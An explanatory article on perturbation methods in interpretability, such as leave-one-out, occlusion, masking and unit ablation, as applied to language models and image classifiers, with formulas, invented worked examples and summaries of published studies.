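# Perturbing inputs to inspect the internal components of language models

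## The basic experiment: change the input, read a unit

Input perturbation is a method in interpretability, the branch of machine learning concerned with how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher runs a network on an input, changes one part of the input, runs the network again, and compares the value of an internal component across the two runs. If removing a word makes the value fall sharply, the value depended strongly on that word. Researchers first applied the method to photographs and now apply it to language models, where the parts to change are words and the components can number in the hundreds of thousands.

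Such an experiment shows what a component responds to. Finding out whether the component also affects the model's answer takes a separate experiment.

### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). It is usually trained to predict the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps by which a transformer, the standard design, makes this prediction.

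The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and every earlier one, gathers information according to those weights, and adds the result to the current position's stream. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, which gives the activations of the layer's neurons. A second matrix then converts these activations into a vector that is added to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary,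 and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The heads in these models attend only to the current and earlier positions, so changing a word can alter activations at its own position and later ones, but not at earlier ones. For example, replacing "river" in "The river bank flooded" can change the activations at "bank" and "flooded", but not at "The".

### Neurons, heads and learned features

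A unit is any component whose value a researcher can record during a run, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In a language model, a unit usually has one activation per token, so a ten-token sentence gives ten numbers. An attention head's output is a vector, so the researcher has to compare whole vectors or reduce each one to a number. Even Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

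Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret in perturbation experiments even though they seem like the natural unit to read. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Deleting a citation would lower its activation, but so would deleting a Korean word from some other text, and a researcher couldn't tell from either result alone what the neuron is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports the same problem with attention heads.

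The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. If "written in French" adds 1 to the number and "mentions a dog" subtracts 1, a positive value means French and a negative value means a dog. The scheme fails only on French texts that mention a dog, where the two cancel to zero. If each property appears independently in one text out of a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand texts, so rare features can share a dimension with few errors. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perfectly separate feature directions by 45 degrees makes each of two neurons respond to both features, with no information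 lost.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the mixing. Researchers train it on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list z, and its decoder rebuilds h from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b so that the rebuilt ĥ stays close to h, and the function σ helps keep most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is one SAE feature, and its value is that feature's activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a feature by its encoder weights, which determine which internal states switch it on, and its decoder weights, which give the direction it then adds to the residual stream. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* splits a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences,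 legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew text.

SAE features are cleaner units than neurons, but the activations rebuilt from them leave out some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an SAE with 16 million features. When its reconstructions were inserted into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The case against neurons is also weaker than it looked a few years ago. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computation as SAE features do, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers still run perturbation experiments on both neurons and SAE features.

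### What to change and what to record

An experimenter can change a word in the input and record the model's prediction. This input-to-output measurement shows which words mattered to the answer, but it doesn't use anything inside the model. Ferrando and colleagues give the usual formula as the probability of a particular next token on the full text minus its probability with one token removed.

In the input-to-unit measurement, we change a word in the input and record a unit's activation to see which words drive that unit. An early related measure is the omission score in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016), which measures how far a network's internal representation of a sentence moves when one word is removed. That score covers the whole representation, but the same procedure works for a single neuron.

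In the unit-to-output measurement, the experimenter keeps the text fixed, alters the unit during the run, and records how the prediction changes. Liu and Deng do this by setting one SAE feature to zero, which removes only that feature's contribution from the residual stream at that point. Other versions replace the unit's value with its value from a run on a different input (activation patching) or add the feature's direction to shift the generated text in a chosen way (steering).

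Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, rightly class both input-to-unit and unit-to-output experiments as causal. Deleting a word is an intervention, so if the unit's activation drops, the deletion caused the drop. This shows that the word affects the unit, but it doesn't test whether the unit affects the answer. A paper that reports "causal" evidence about a unit may have tested either link.

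### The leave-one-out score

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, describe leave-one-out as the most straightforward perturbation strategy: remove one piece and see what changes. For a unit u, an input x and a part i of that input, the score is

a_u(x) − a_u(x with part i hidden)

where a_u is the unit's activation. A positive score means that the part was raising the activation, and a negative score means that it was holding the activation down. A score near zero means that hiding the part made little difference while the rest of the input stayed in place.

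The formula doesn't specify what replaces the hidden part or where to read the unit. Deleting a word can give a different score from swapping it for another. The unit has an activation at every token, so the experimenter can either pick a token that appears in both versions or take the highest activation anywhere in the text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) uses the highest activation when checking whether a description fits a feature.

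In an invented example, a unit has an activation of 5.0 at the token "bank" in "The river bank flooded". The experimenter replaces "river" with "old", and the activation at "bank" falls to 0.5. The leave-one-out score for "river" is therefore 5.0 − 0.5 = 4.5. Replacing "The" with "A" lowers the activation only to 4.9, a score of 0.1. These scores suggest that the unit detects the riverside sense of "bank", but they are not enough to establish it.

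After "flooded", the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.30 in the river sentence and 0.29 in the other one, and the probabilities of the other likely next tokens change just as little. So the unit responds strongly to "river", but there is no sign that the model uses it to choose the next token. A full stop may be equally likely whichever kind of bank floods. Later layers may not use the unit at all, or may use it only further on in the text, where the kind of bank affects what comes next. Or something else that changed may cancel the unit's effect on the prediction.

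To tell these apart, the experimenter has to keep "river" in the sentence, force the unit from 5.0 down to 0.5, and see whether the probabilities change. The test is worth repeating on several sentences, including some whose continuation depends on the kind of bank. If the probabilities don't change in any of them, the model does not need the unit for those predictions, even if the unit reliably tracks rivers.

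Even if replacing "river" had changed the next-token probabilities a lot, that would not show that this unit was responsible, because changing one word changes the activations of many units at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared runs on original and altered inputs and found that about 10,700 to 31,100 SAE features per example had different activations. Any one of them could have changed along with the answer without contributing to it.

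### Units that respond and units that matter

The gap in the invented example is common in real models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave two scores to SAE features sampled from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. A feature's input score is high when the tokens that most strongly activate it match the tokens its decoder direction favours. Its output score is high when strengthening the feature makes those tokens more probable. Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed.

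One of their features, from layer 8, activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is about five in a million. Turning it up very high made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Its input score is zero because the words that activate it are not the ones it promotes. A leave-one-out test could still find the words that activate it, but they would be a poor guide to what the feature does.

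Sometimes describing a unit requires both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it shifts the model's output towards war. The feature therefore seems to promote war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who only deleted words from the input and measured the activation would have called it a business feature.

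Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, from "some readout can detect this property in the activations" to "this account predicts behaviour it was not fitted to". The fifth level, the claim that a feature drives behaviour, requires an intervention on the feature itself. A leave-one-out score alone cannot support that claim because it doesn't involve intervening on the feature.

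### Gradients, top-activating examples and probes

Researchers can also inspect a model's activations with methods that take less work than perturbation. A gradient measures how fast a unit's activation would change if the input vectors moved by a tiny amount. One backward pass gives a value for every token, whereas leave-one-out needs a new run for each word. But removing a word is not a tiny change, and the gradient can be close to zero on a unit near its maximum even if removing the word would make the activation drop sharply. Perturbation measures the actual change, but it may feed the model text unlike its training data. Another method is to read the texts on which a unit's activation is highest, called top-activating examples, and look for what they share. This requires no intervention, but if every example mentions both a river and water, reading more of them will not show which word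 drives the unit. Deleting one word at a time might. A third method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers placed in a network's hidden layers. A probe can show that the activations contain information about a property without showing that the model uses it.

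These methods work well together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) started with features that activate on reasoning text, found the tokens that activated each feature most, and inserted three of them into text with no reasoning. If the activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the feature counted as driven by those tokens. It would be hard to tell from reading examples whether a feature responds to the tokens or to the reasoning, since reasoning text is full of the same words.

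With probes, two recent experiments put numbers on the gap between presence and use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, yet removing the directions it relied on cost no accuracy there. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points. I would not go as far as calling the depth information unused, 

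since further tests by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the same directions help to determine where attention goes. "Not needed in the residual stream" is the safer reading.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Switching off 16 features that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and switching off 54 flipped it on 27%. Switching off features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6% of answers, and switching off random features flipped 1%. However,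 switching off the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as switching off the shared ones.

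## Occlusion in image networks: from class scores to single units

One of the first occlusion experiments showed that what a unit responds to can differ from what the network uses to classify an image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slid a grey square over photographs and recorded both an internal activation and the network's classification output at each position. For a photograph of a car, the two were most sensitive to different parts of the picture.

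They used a convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition at the time, which passes small filters over an image. A filter is a grid of weights (7 by 7 pixels in the first layer here). At each position it gives one number, which is high when the pixels underneath match the filter's pattern. The numbers from all positions form a grid called a feature map. Filters in the next layer pass over these maps, so deeper layers can respond to larger and more complex patterns. This network has five such layers, with 256 feature maps in the fifth. The last layers combine information from the whole image and give a probability for each of 1,000 classes. Researchers usually treat a whole feature map as one unit, because a single filter produces every number in it.

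### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network recognises the object itself or guesses from the surroundings. They first ran it on the intact photograph and picked the layer-5 feature map with the strongest response. Then they put the grey square in one place, ran the network again, and recorded the map's total activation, the probability of the correct class and the most probable class. Repeating this across the photograph gave a heat map for the unit and another for the answer. As a leave-one-out score for the unit, with the square at position p and r running over the positions in the feature map, the measurement is

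Σ_r a_r(x) − Σ_r a_r(x with the square at p)

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face with a square lowered both the map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not the ball, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

The correct label for the car picture was "car wheel". The strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" fell most when the square covered the wheel. In a third photograph, which showed an Afghan hound among other objects, the strongest map responded to faces, but the classifier's output depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the mismatch to the classifier's use of several feature maps.

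Even the Pomeranian case does not show that the face map produced the answer, because covering the face can change many of the 256 maps at once. The other two photographs show that the strongest unit in a layer can be a poor guide to what the answer depends on. Three photographs, with one feature map each, are too few to tell how often that happens.

The experiment better supports a claim about the unit alone. Zeiler and Fergus built a separate tool that projects a feature map's activity back into pixels to show which structure in the image activated it. When the square covered the image region that the projection showed, the map's activation dropped sharply, as it should if the tool had found the right structure.

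### Occluding the image for every unit

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) extended occlusion from one feature map per photograph to the units of whole layers. They compared two networks with the same architecture. One had learned to sort 1.3 million images into 1,000 object categories, and the other to sort 2.4 million images into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They suspected that the scene network had learned to detect objects even though its training images had no object labels.

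They first tested which objects the network needed to classify a scene. Starting from a correctly classified image in which people had outlined every object, they repeatedly removed the object whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The last image it classified correctly contained roughly the minimum it needed. For bedrooms, this simplified image kept the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Bookstores kept a bookcase in 96% of cases, and art galleries kept paintings in 81%. The network's answers therefore depended heavily on objects, though this test did not involve any internal units.

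To study the units, they measured receptive fields. The receptive field of a unit at one position is the part of the image that can affect its value there. The network's architecture sets a theoretical maximum, but pixels near the edge of that area may have almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues estimated the region that matters in practice as follows:

1. They ran about 200,000 images through the network and kept those with the highest activations for the unit.
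2. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a different place. The patches sat on a grid with a spacing of 3 pixels.
3. They ran every copy and recorded how far the unit's activation changed from its value on the original. Plotting the changes by position gave a "discrepancy map".
4. They shifted each map so that the place where the unit had responded most strongly was at the centre, then averaged the maps.

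Without the re-centring, the average for a unit that responds to lamps would be blurred, because lamps appear in different places in different photographs. The table lists the side length of the receptive fields in pixels, treating each field as a square.

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
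| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In the first layer, the measured and theoretical sizes nearly agree. At pool5, a typical unit in the scene network responds to a region 72 pixels wide out of a possible 195, or about 14% of the area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reached a similar conclusion from theory, finding that influence within the field falls off roughly as a Gaussian, so the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. The measured sizes could still be somewhat low. Covering an 11-pixel patch may have little effect where the surrounding pixels carry the same information, and the measurement covers only images that activate the unit strongly.

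Once they knew a unit's real field, Zhou and colleagues could crop images to the region that had activated it. They showed crowd workers the top 60 cropped images for each unit and asked them to name the common theme, mark the images that did not fit, and assign the theme to one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Themes in the early layers were mostly colours and simple shapes, while the later layers had many more objects and scenes. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 did not detect objects.

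The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). This fits the idea that the network uses these units to classify scenes, but the evidence was indirect because nobody had yet switched one off.

We may also learn little about a unit from a label based on its top images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used occlusion to test how well people could predict a unit's activation. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit. One copy had a 90-pixel square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had the square where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Without example images they were right 60%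 of the time, against 50% for guessing. Seeing nine example images for the unit, either real photographs or synthetic images optimised to activate it, raised this only to between 66% and 68%. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered scored 63%. Some units were much easier to predict than others.

### Replacing a patch with plausible content

A grey square removes what was underneath, but it also adds a grey square, and a unit might respond to the new edges. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, tried to avoid this by filling the hole with content that could plausibly have been there. They did it several times with different fillings and averaged the results. If i is the hidden patch and v a possible filling, the probability of class c without the patch is

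p(c | x without i) = Σ_v p(v | rest of x) · p(c | x with v in place of i)

They tried two ways of choosing the fillings. In marginal sampling, the filling comes from the same location in another photograph, regardless of the surrounding pixels. In conditional sampling, a simple statistical model generates the filling from the pixels around the hole. Most of their experiments used conditional sampling with 10-pixel patches, a surrounding region 14 pixels wide, and ten fillings for each position.

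They compared the two probabilities by their odds, p/(1 − p):

score = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without i)

Suppose hiding a patch lowers the probability of "ostrich" from 0.8 to 0.5. The odds fall from 4 to 1, so the score is 2. A negative score means the patch was evidence against the class. The patches overlap, so each pixel's final score is the average over the patches that contained it.

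The same procedure works for a hidden unit. The score is the unit's activation on the original image minus its average activation over the filled versions. Zintgraf and colleagues applied this to GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, and averaged the results over each feature map. In a middle layer, one feature map responded mostly to animals' eyes across several photographs, and another mostly to the background. They also gave a formula for hiding one internal unit and measuring a later one, which would test a link inside the network. However, the hidden-layer visualizations they show come from changing the image.

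With conditional sampling, a patch can score near zero even if the unit depends heavily on what the patch shows. If a patch of blue sky is surrounded by more sky, the model fills the hole with nearly the same blue, and the activation hardly changes. Zintgraf and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it directs attention to pixels that carry information of their own, and their heat maps do follow objects more closely than those from marginal sampling. But it can hide part of what a unit responds to.

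Their results also show why it matters where we read the output. The final softmax makes the class probabilities add up to one, so "Pomeranian" can lose probability either because there is less evidence for a Pomeranian or because there is more evidence for another class. For a photograph of an elephant, the three most probable classes were all types of elephant. Their heat maps looked alike just before the softmax but differed after it, where the ears separated the top class from the other two.

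The main drawback is computing time. A 10-pixel window has about 46,000 possible positions on a 224-pixel image, so ten fillings at each position require about 460,000 runs. Analyzing one photograph took an average of 20 minutes on AlexNet, the simplest of the three networks tested, and 70 minutes on VGG, the slowest.

### Switching units off

To test whether a unit contributes to the answer, researchers have to change the unit instead of the image. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this in VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

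They first labeled each unit automatically. They marked the image regions where a unit's activation was in its top 1%, and compared these with the regions that a separate program had identified as snow, trees, airplanes and so on. They scored each match by dividing the area of overlap by the total area that either one covered. Together, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object. Unit 150 matched airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the network's scene labels. Its overlap score was only 9%, but a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else) of 85.6%.

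Then they forced units to output zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could tell each kind of scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four lowered the accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When only the top 20 units were left on, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy but lost almost all ability to classify other scenes.

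The pattern held for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues chose the important units using training images and measured accuracy on separate images, so the result is not an artifact of how they selected the units.

Switching off units shows that a small group of them has a large effect on one particular answer, which the sliding square could not show. It does not prove that the labels are complete, since switching off a "snow" unit also removes its response to anything else.

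### Are these units object detectors?

The case for studying single units came under attack from two directions, one concerning their importance and the other their names.

Morcos and colleagues raised the question of importance in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured a unit's class selectivity by comparing μ_A, its average activation on its favourite class, with μ_rest, its average on all other classes:

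(μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

Then they switched units off and found that highly selective units were no more important to the network's accuracy than unselective ones. In one set of small networks, the selective units were less important (a correlation of −0.43), mostly because of the early layers. Researchers who focus on the most selective units may therefore overlook others that matter at least as much to accuracy.

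Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. When they switched off a unit that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. Switching off a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Chance alone would make any unit's worst-hit class look somewhat bad, but not this bad, and the damaged classes matched what the units responded to. The paper also confirmed the original finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its overall importance, though selectivity does predict well how much removing the unit damages its worst-hit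 class.

This seems to settle the narrow point, but removing one unit at a time has limits. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that several units may do the same job, in which case switching off one shows little. Removal also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units at all. To study this, they added a term to the training objective that raises or lowers selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters for learning early in training, so a test on the finished network could miss its role.

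Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) raised the objection about names in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They examined an AlexNet unit that counts as an excellent butterfly detector under the 2014 precision test, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified monarchs in the dataset, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the lower threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs. In three other networks, the units with the best overlap scores for "bus" all fell short of 75% precision, and one scored zero.

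The false-alarm figure overstates how poorly the unit discriminates, because monarchs made up only about one image in 580. Even a threshold that excluded 90% of the other images would let in about 72,000 of them, and more than 98% of the images above it would be false alarms. Similarly, if the airplane unit has the same error rate for airplanes and other images, its 85.6% balanced accuracy would mean that about 99% of the images it picked out from 1,000 equally common classes were not airplanes. The two groups' results are therefore compatible. The 5% figure is more damaging, because it shows how little can be learned about the rest of a unit's behaviour from its top 60 images.

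The best reply to Gale and colleagues is the evidence from removing units, some of which predates their paper. They accept that removing selective units tends to hurt the matching classes more than others, but they don't think this justifies calling the units "object detectors". They also concede that how selective a detector must be is partly a matter of terminology. They have the better case about the name. The butterfly unit probably responds to some feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere, and "butterfly detector" makes it sound more reliable than it is. But a unit can be a bad detector on its own and still be important to the network, which combines it with hundreds of others.

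### Why photographs suit occlusion

Images have some advantages over text for occlusion experiments. An image is a fixed grid, so covering one patch leaves every other pixel in place, and the experimenter can compare the same positions before and after. Units in a convolutional network also have local receptive fields, whereas attention in a language model can bring in information from any earlier token. A patch wholly outside a convolutional unit's theoretical receptive field cannot affect it, which rules out most of the image for units in the early layers.

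Grey is also a fairly neutral replacement value. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average image from each photograph before giving it to the network, so a grey close to that average enters as numbers near zero and adds little to any filter's sum. But in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out more and more 16-pixel patches and found that a standard convolutional network began to classify images as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze". Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour gave much the same result. Covering one small square changes the image less than covering dozens of patches, but it is still safer to check a result with more than one kind of filling.

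Jain and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using vision transformers, which treat an image as a set of patch tokens. The experimenter can drop a token altogether, and the remaining ones keep their original position information. The researchers remark that words are also easy to remove from a sentence, but the words after a deleted one normally move up to close the gap, and what is left may no longer be a sentence.

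## Hiding words instead of pixels

Deleting a word shifts the rest of the sentence. An experimenter can avoid this by replacing the word instead, but a unit may then respond to the replacement. A leave-one-out score in text therefore depends partly on how the experimenter hid the word.

### One sentence, five ways to hide a word

In another invented example, a unit has an activation of 5.0 at "bank" in "The muddy river bank flooded", and the experimenter wants to know how much of that activation comes from "river".

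| Method | What the model receives | Position of "bank" | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The muddy bank flooded | third | Later words move up one place |
| Zero vector | The muddy ▢ bank flooded, with zeros at ▢ | fourth | One input vector matches no word |
| Mask or padding token | The muddy ▢ bank flooded, with a special token at ▢ | fourth | The token may be unfamiliar to the model |
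| Blocked attention | All five words, but no other position can read "river" | fourth | Attention heads have one word fewer to draw on |
| Sampled word | The muddy canal bank flooded | fourth | The new word has a meaning of its own |

Deleting "river" happens to leave a grammatical sentence, because "river" only modifies "bank". Deleting "bank" would also leave one, but it would remove the token where the experimenter measures the unit's activation. In a model that processes text from left to right, the words after "bank" cannot affect the activation there, whether or not they are grammatical, so hiding "flooded" gives a score of zero by any method.

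A zero vector does not fully remove a word. Attention heads can still give weight to its position, which leaves less for the real words. A mask token is a better placeholder in BERT, a language model that reads in both directions and learns by guessing hidden words. As Wu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Perturbed Masking* (2020), BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens and replaces 80% of those with the mask token. Models that learn by predicting the next token normally never see a mask, but they often have a padding token, which fills up short texts when a computer processes several at once. Some tools, including Neuron to Graph, use the padding token as the replacement.

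When a word consists of several tokens, the experimenter has to decide how many masks to use. If "muddy" is two tokens, "mud" and "dy", replacing both with a single mask moves "bank" one position earlier. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) uses one mask per word regardless of length, whereas Wu and colleagues mask every token. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in generated text, also replaces k tokens with k masks so that positions match in the two runs. With one mask per token, the number of masks still carries information about the word's length.

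Editing the text before tokenisation can do more damage. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines models that read DNA. In one of them, DNABERT-2, replacing single letters with N broke up multi-letter tokens. After 300 replacements, the average token count for a 512-letter sequence rose from 111.5 to 445.9. Any change in the model's output could come from the lost letters or from the new segmentation.

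Blocking attention avoids both problems, which is why *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it. The experimenter has to block the token from the first layer onwards, because otherwise "bank" may already have picked up information about "river". *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared deleting the most influential word with masking it after BERT had processed the sentence. The two methods' results agreed moderately on sentiment intensity and only weakly on class probabilities. One likely reason is that traces of the word remained after masking, though deletion also changed the positions of other words.

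The last row of the table needs a formula, because a language model can suggest many replacements. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, weight each one by its likelihood in the context:

r(x_i) = f_c(x) − Σ_v p_LM(v | rest of x) · f_c(x with v in place of x_i)

Here f_c is the probability of class c, and p_LM is the probability that the language model gives to the replacement v. This is Zintgraf and colleagues' conditional sampling with words instead of pixels. Harbecke and Alt take the replacements from BERT, which predicts them from the words on both sides of the gap.

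For a unit, we replace f_c with the unit's activation. Suppose the language model gives "river" a probability of 0.60, "canal" 0.25 and "west" 0.15, and the unit's activations with these words are 5.0, 4.6 and 0.6. The probability-weighted average is 4.24, so the score for "river" is 5.0 − 4.24 = 0.76. Swapping in "west" alone would give a score of 4.4. Both scores are correct, but the small one means that "river" adds little to what the other words already imply, while the large one means that the unit's activation depends on having a word for a waterway in that position.

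### Hiding several words at once

"Muddy" also hints at a river, so the unit may stay active when only "river" is gone. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give a formula for hiding blocks of N words. The score for the word at position t is the average effect of hiding each block that contains it:

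φ_N(t) = (1/N) Σ_{j=1…N} [ s(e_1 … e_T) − s(e_1 … e_{t−N−1+j}, Ē, e_{t+j} … e_T) ]

The e's are the word vectors, T is the number of words, and s is the model's score for a class before the softmax. In omission, Ē is empty, so the words on either side become adjacent. In occlusion, Ē is N zero vectors. With N = 2, the score for "river" averages the effects of hiding "muddy river" and "river bank". The formula also works for a unit's activation, but the experimenter would have to read the activation at "flooded", since one of the hidden blocks covers "bank".

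Poerner and colleagues tested both versions on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The networks predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and an explanation counted as correct if it gave the highest score to the verb's subject. Occluding single words identified the subject in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the network, and omitting them did so in 79% to 81%. The researchers suspect that a row of zeros disrupts a sentence less than a missing word does.

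With blocks of seven words, occlusion found the subject in only 63% to 65% of cases, slightly less often than always choosing the word before the verb. Larger blocks worked better for sentiment. That test used texts made by shuffling together sentences from different Yelp reviews, and occlusion succeeded if the top-scoring word came from a review with the predicted sentiment. Hiding seven words at a time instead of one raised its success rate from 74% to 93% in one network. This may be because several words in a review can express the same opinion, whereas a verb usually has one subject.

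### Early studies of internal states

Many occlusion studies on text record only the output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, went further and erased words, single dimensions of word vectors, and hidden units. If L is the network's loss, −log P(correct label), the importance of a part d is the average relative increase in loss when d is gone:

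I(d) = average of [L(without d) − L] / L

The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, but its reported scores follow the sign used here. In the best of three sentiment networks, "masterpiece" had an importance of 104, compared with 3.3 in the simplest network. Dividing by L inflates the score when a network gives the correct answer a probability near 1, because the loss is then close to zero. A negative score means the network does better without the word. For example, erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" lowered the loss by 82%.

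Their results on word vectors show that a dimension can be important to a trained network and still be replaceable. They trained small networks on tasks such as identifying parts of speech, using word vectors of 50 numbers each from a standard set called GloVe. Dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant, and accuracy on parts of speech rose from 91.2% to 91.5%. Both dimensions track how common a word is. The remaining dimensions therefore contained enough information to make up for the loss of dimension 31. Among the hidden units, importance was spread more evenly in the higher layers.

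Li and colleagues measured how words affect the output and how units affect the output, but not how words affect units. In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi came closer to that missing measurement. They compute the omission score from the network's internal vector h at the end of the sentence:

omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h(S), h(S without word i))

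The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, so a word that makes no difference scores zero. They applied the score to two recurrent networks that shared word vectors and learned from the same image captions. One predicted features of the picture from its caption, and the other predicted the next word.

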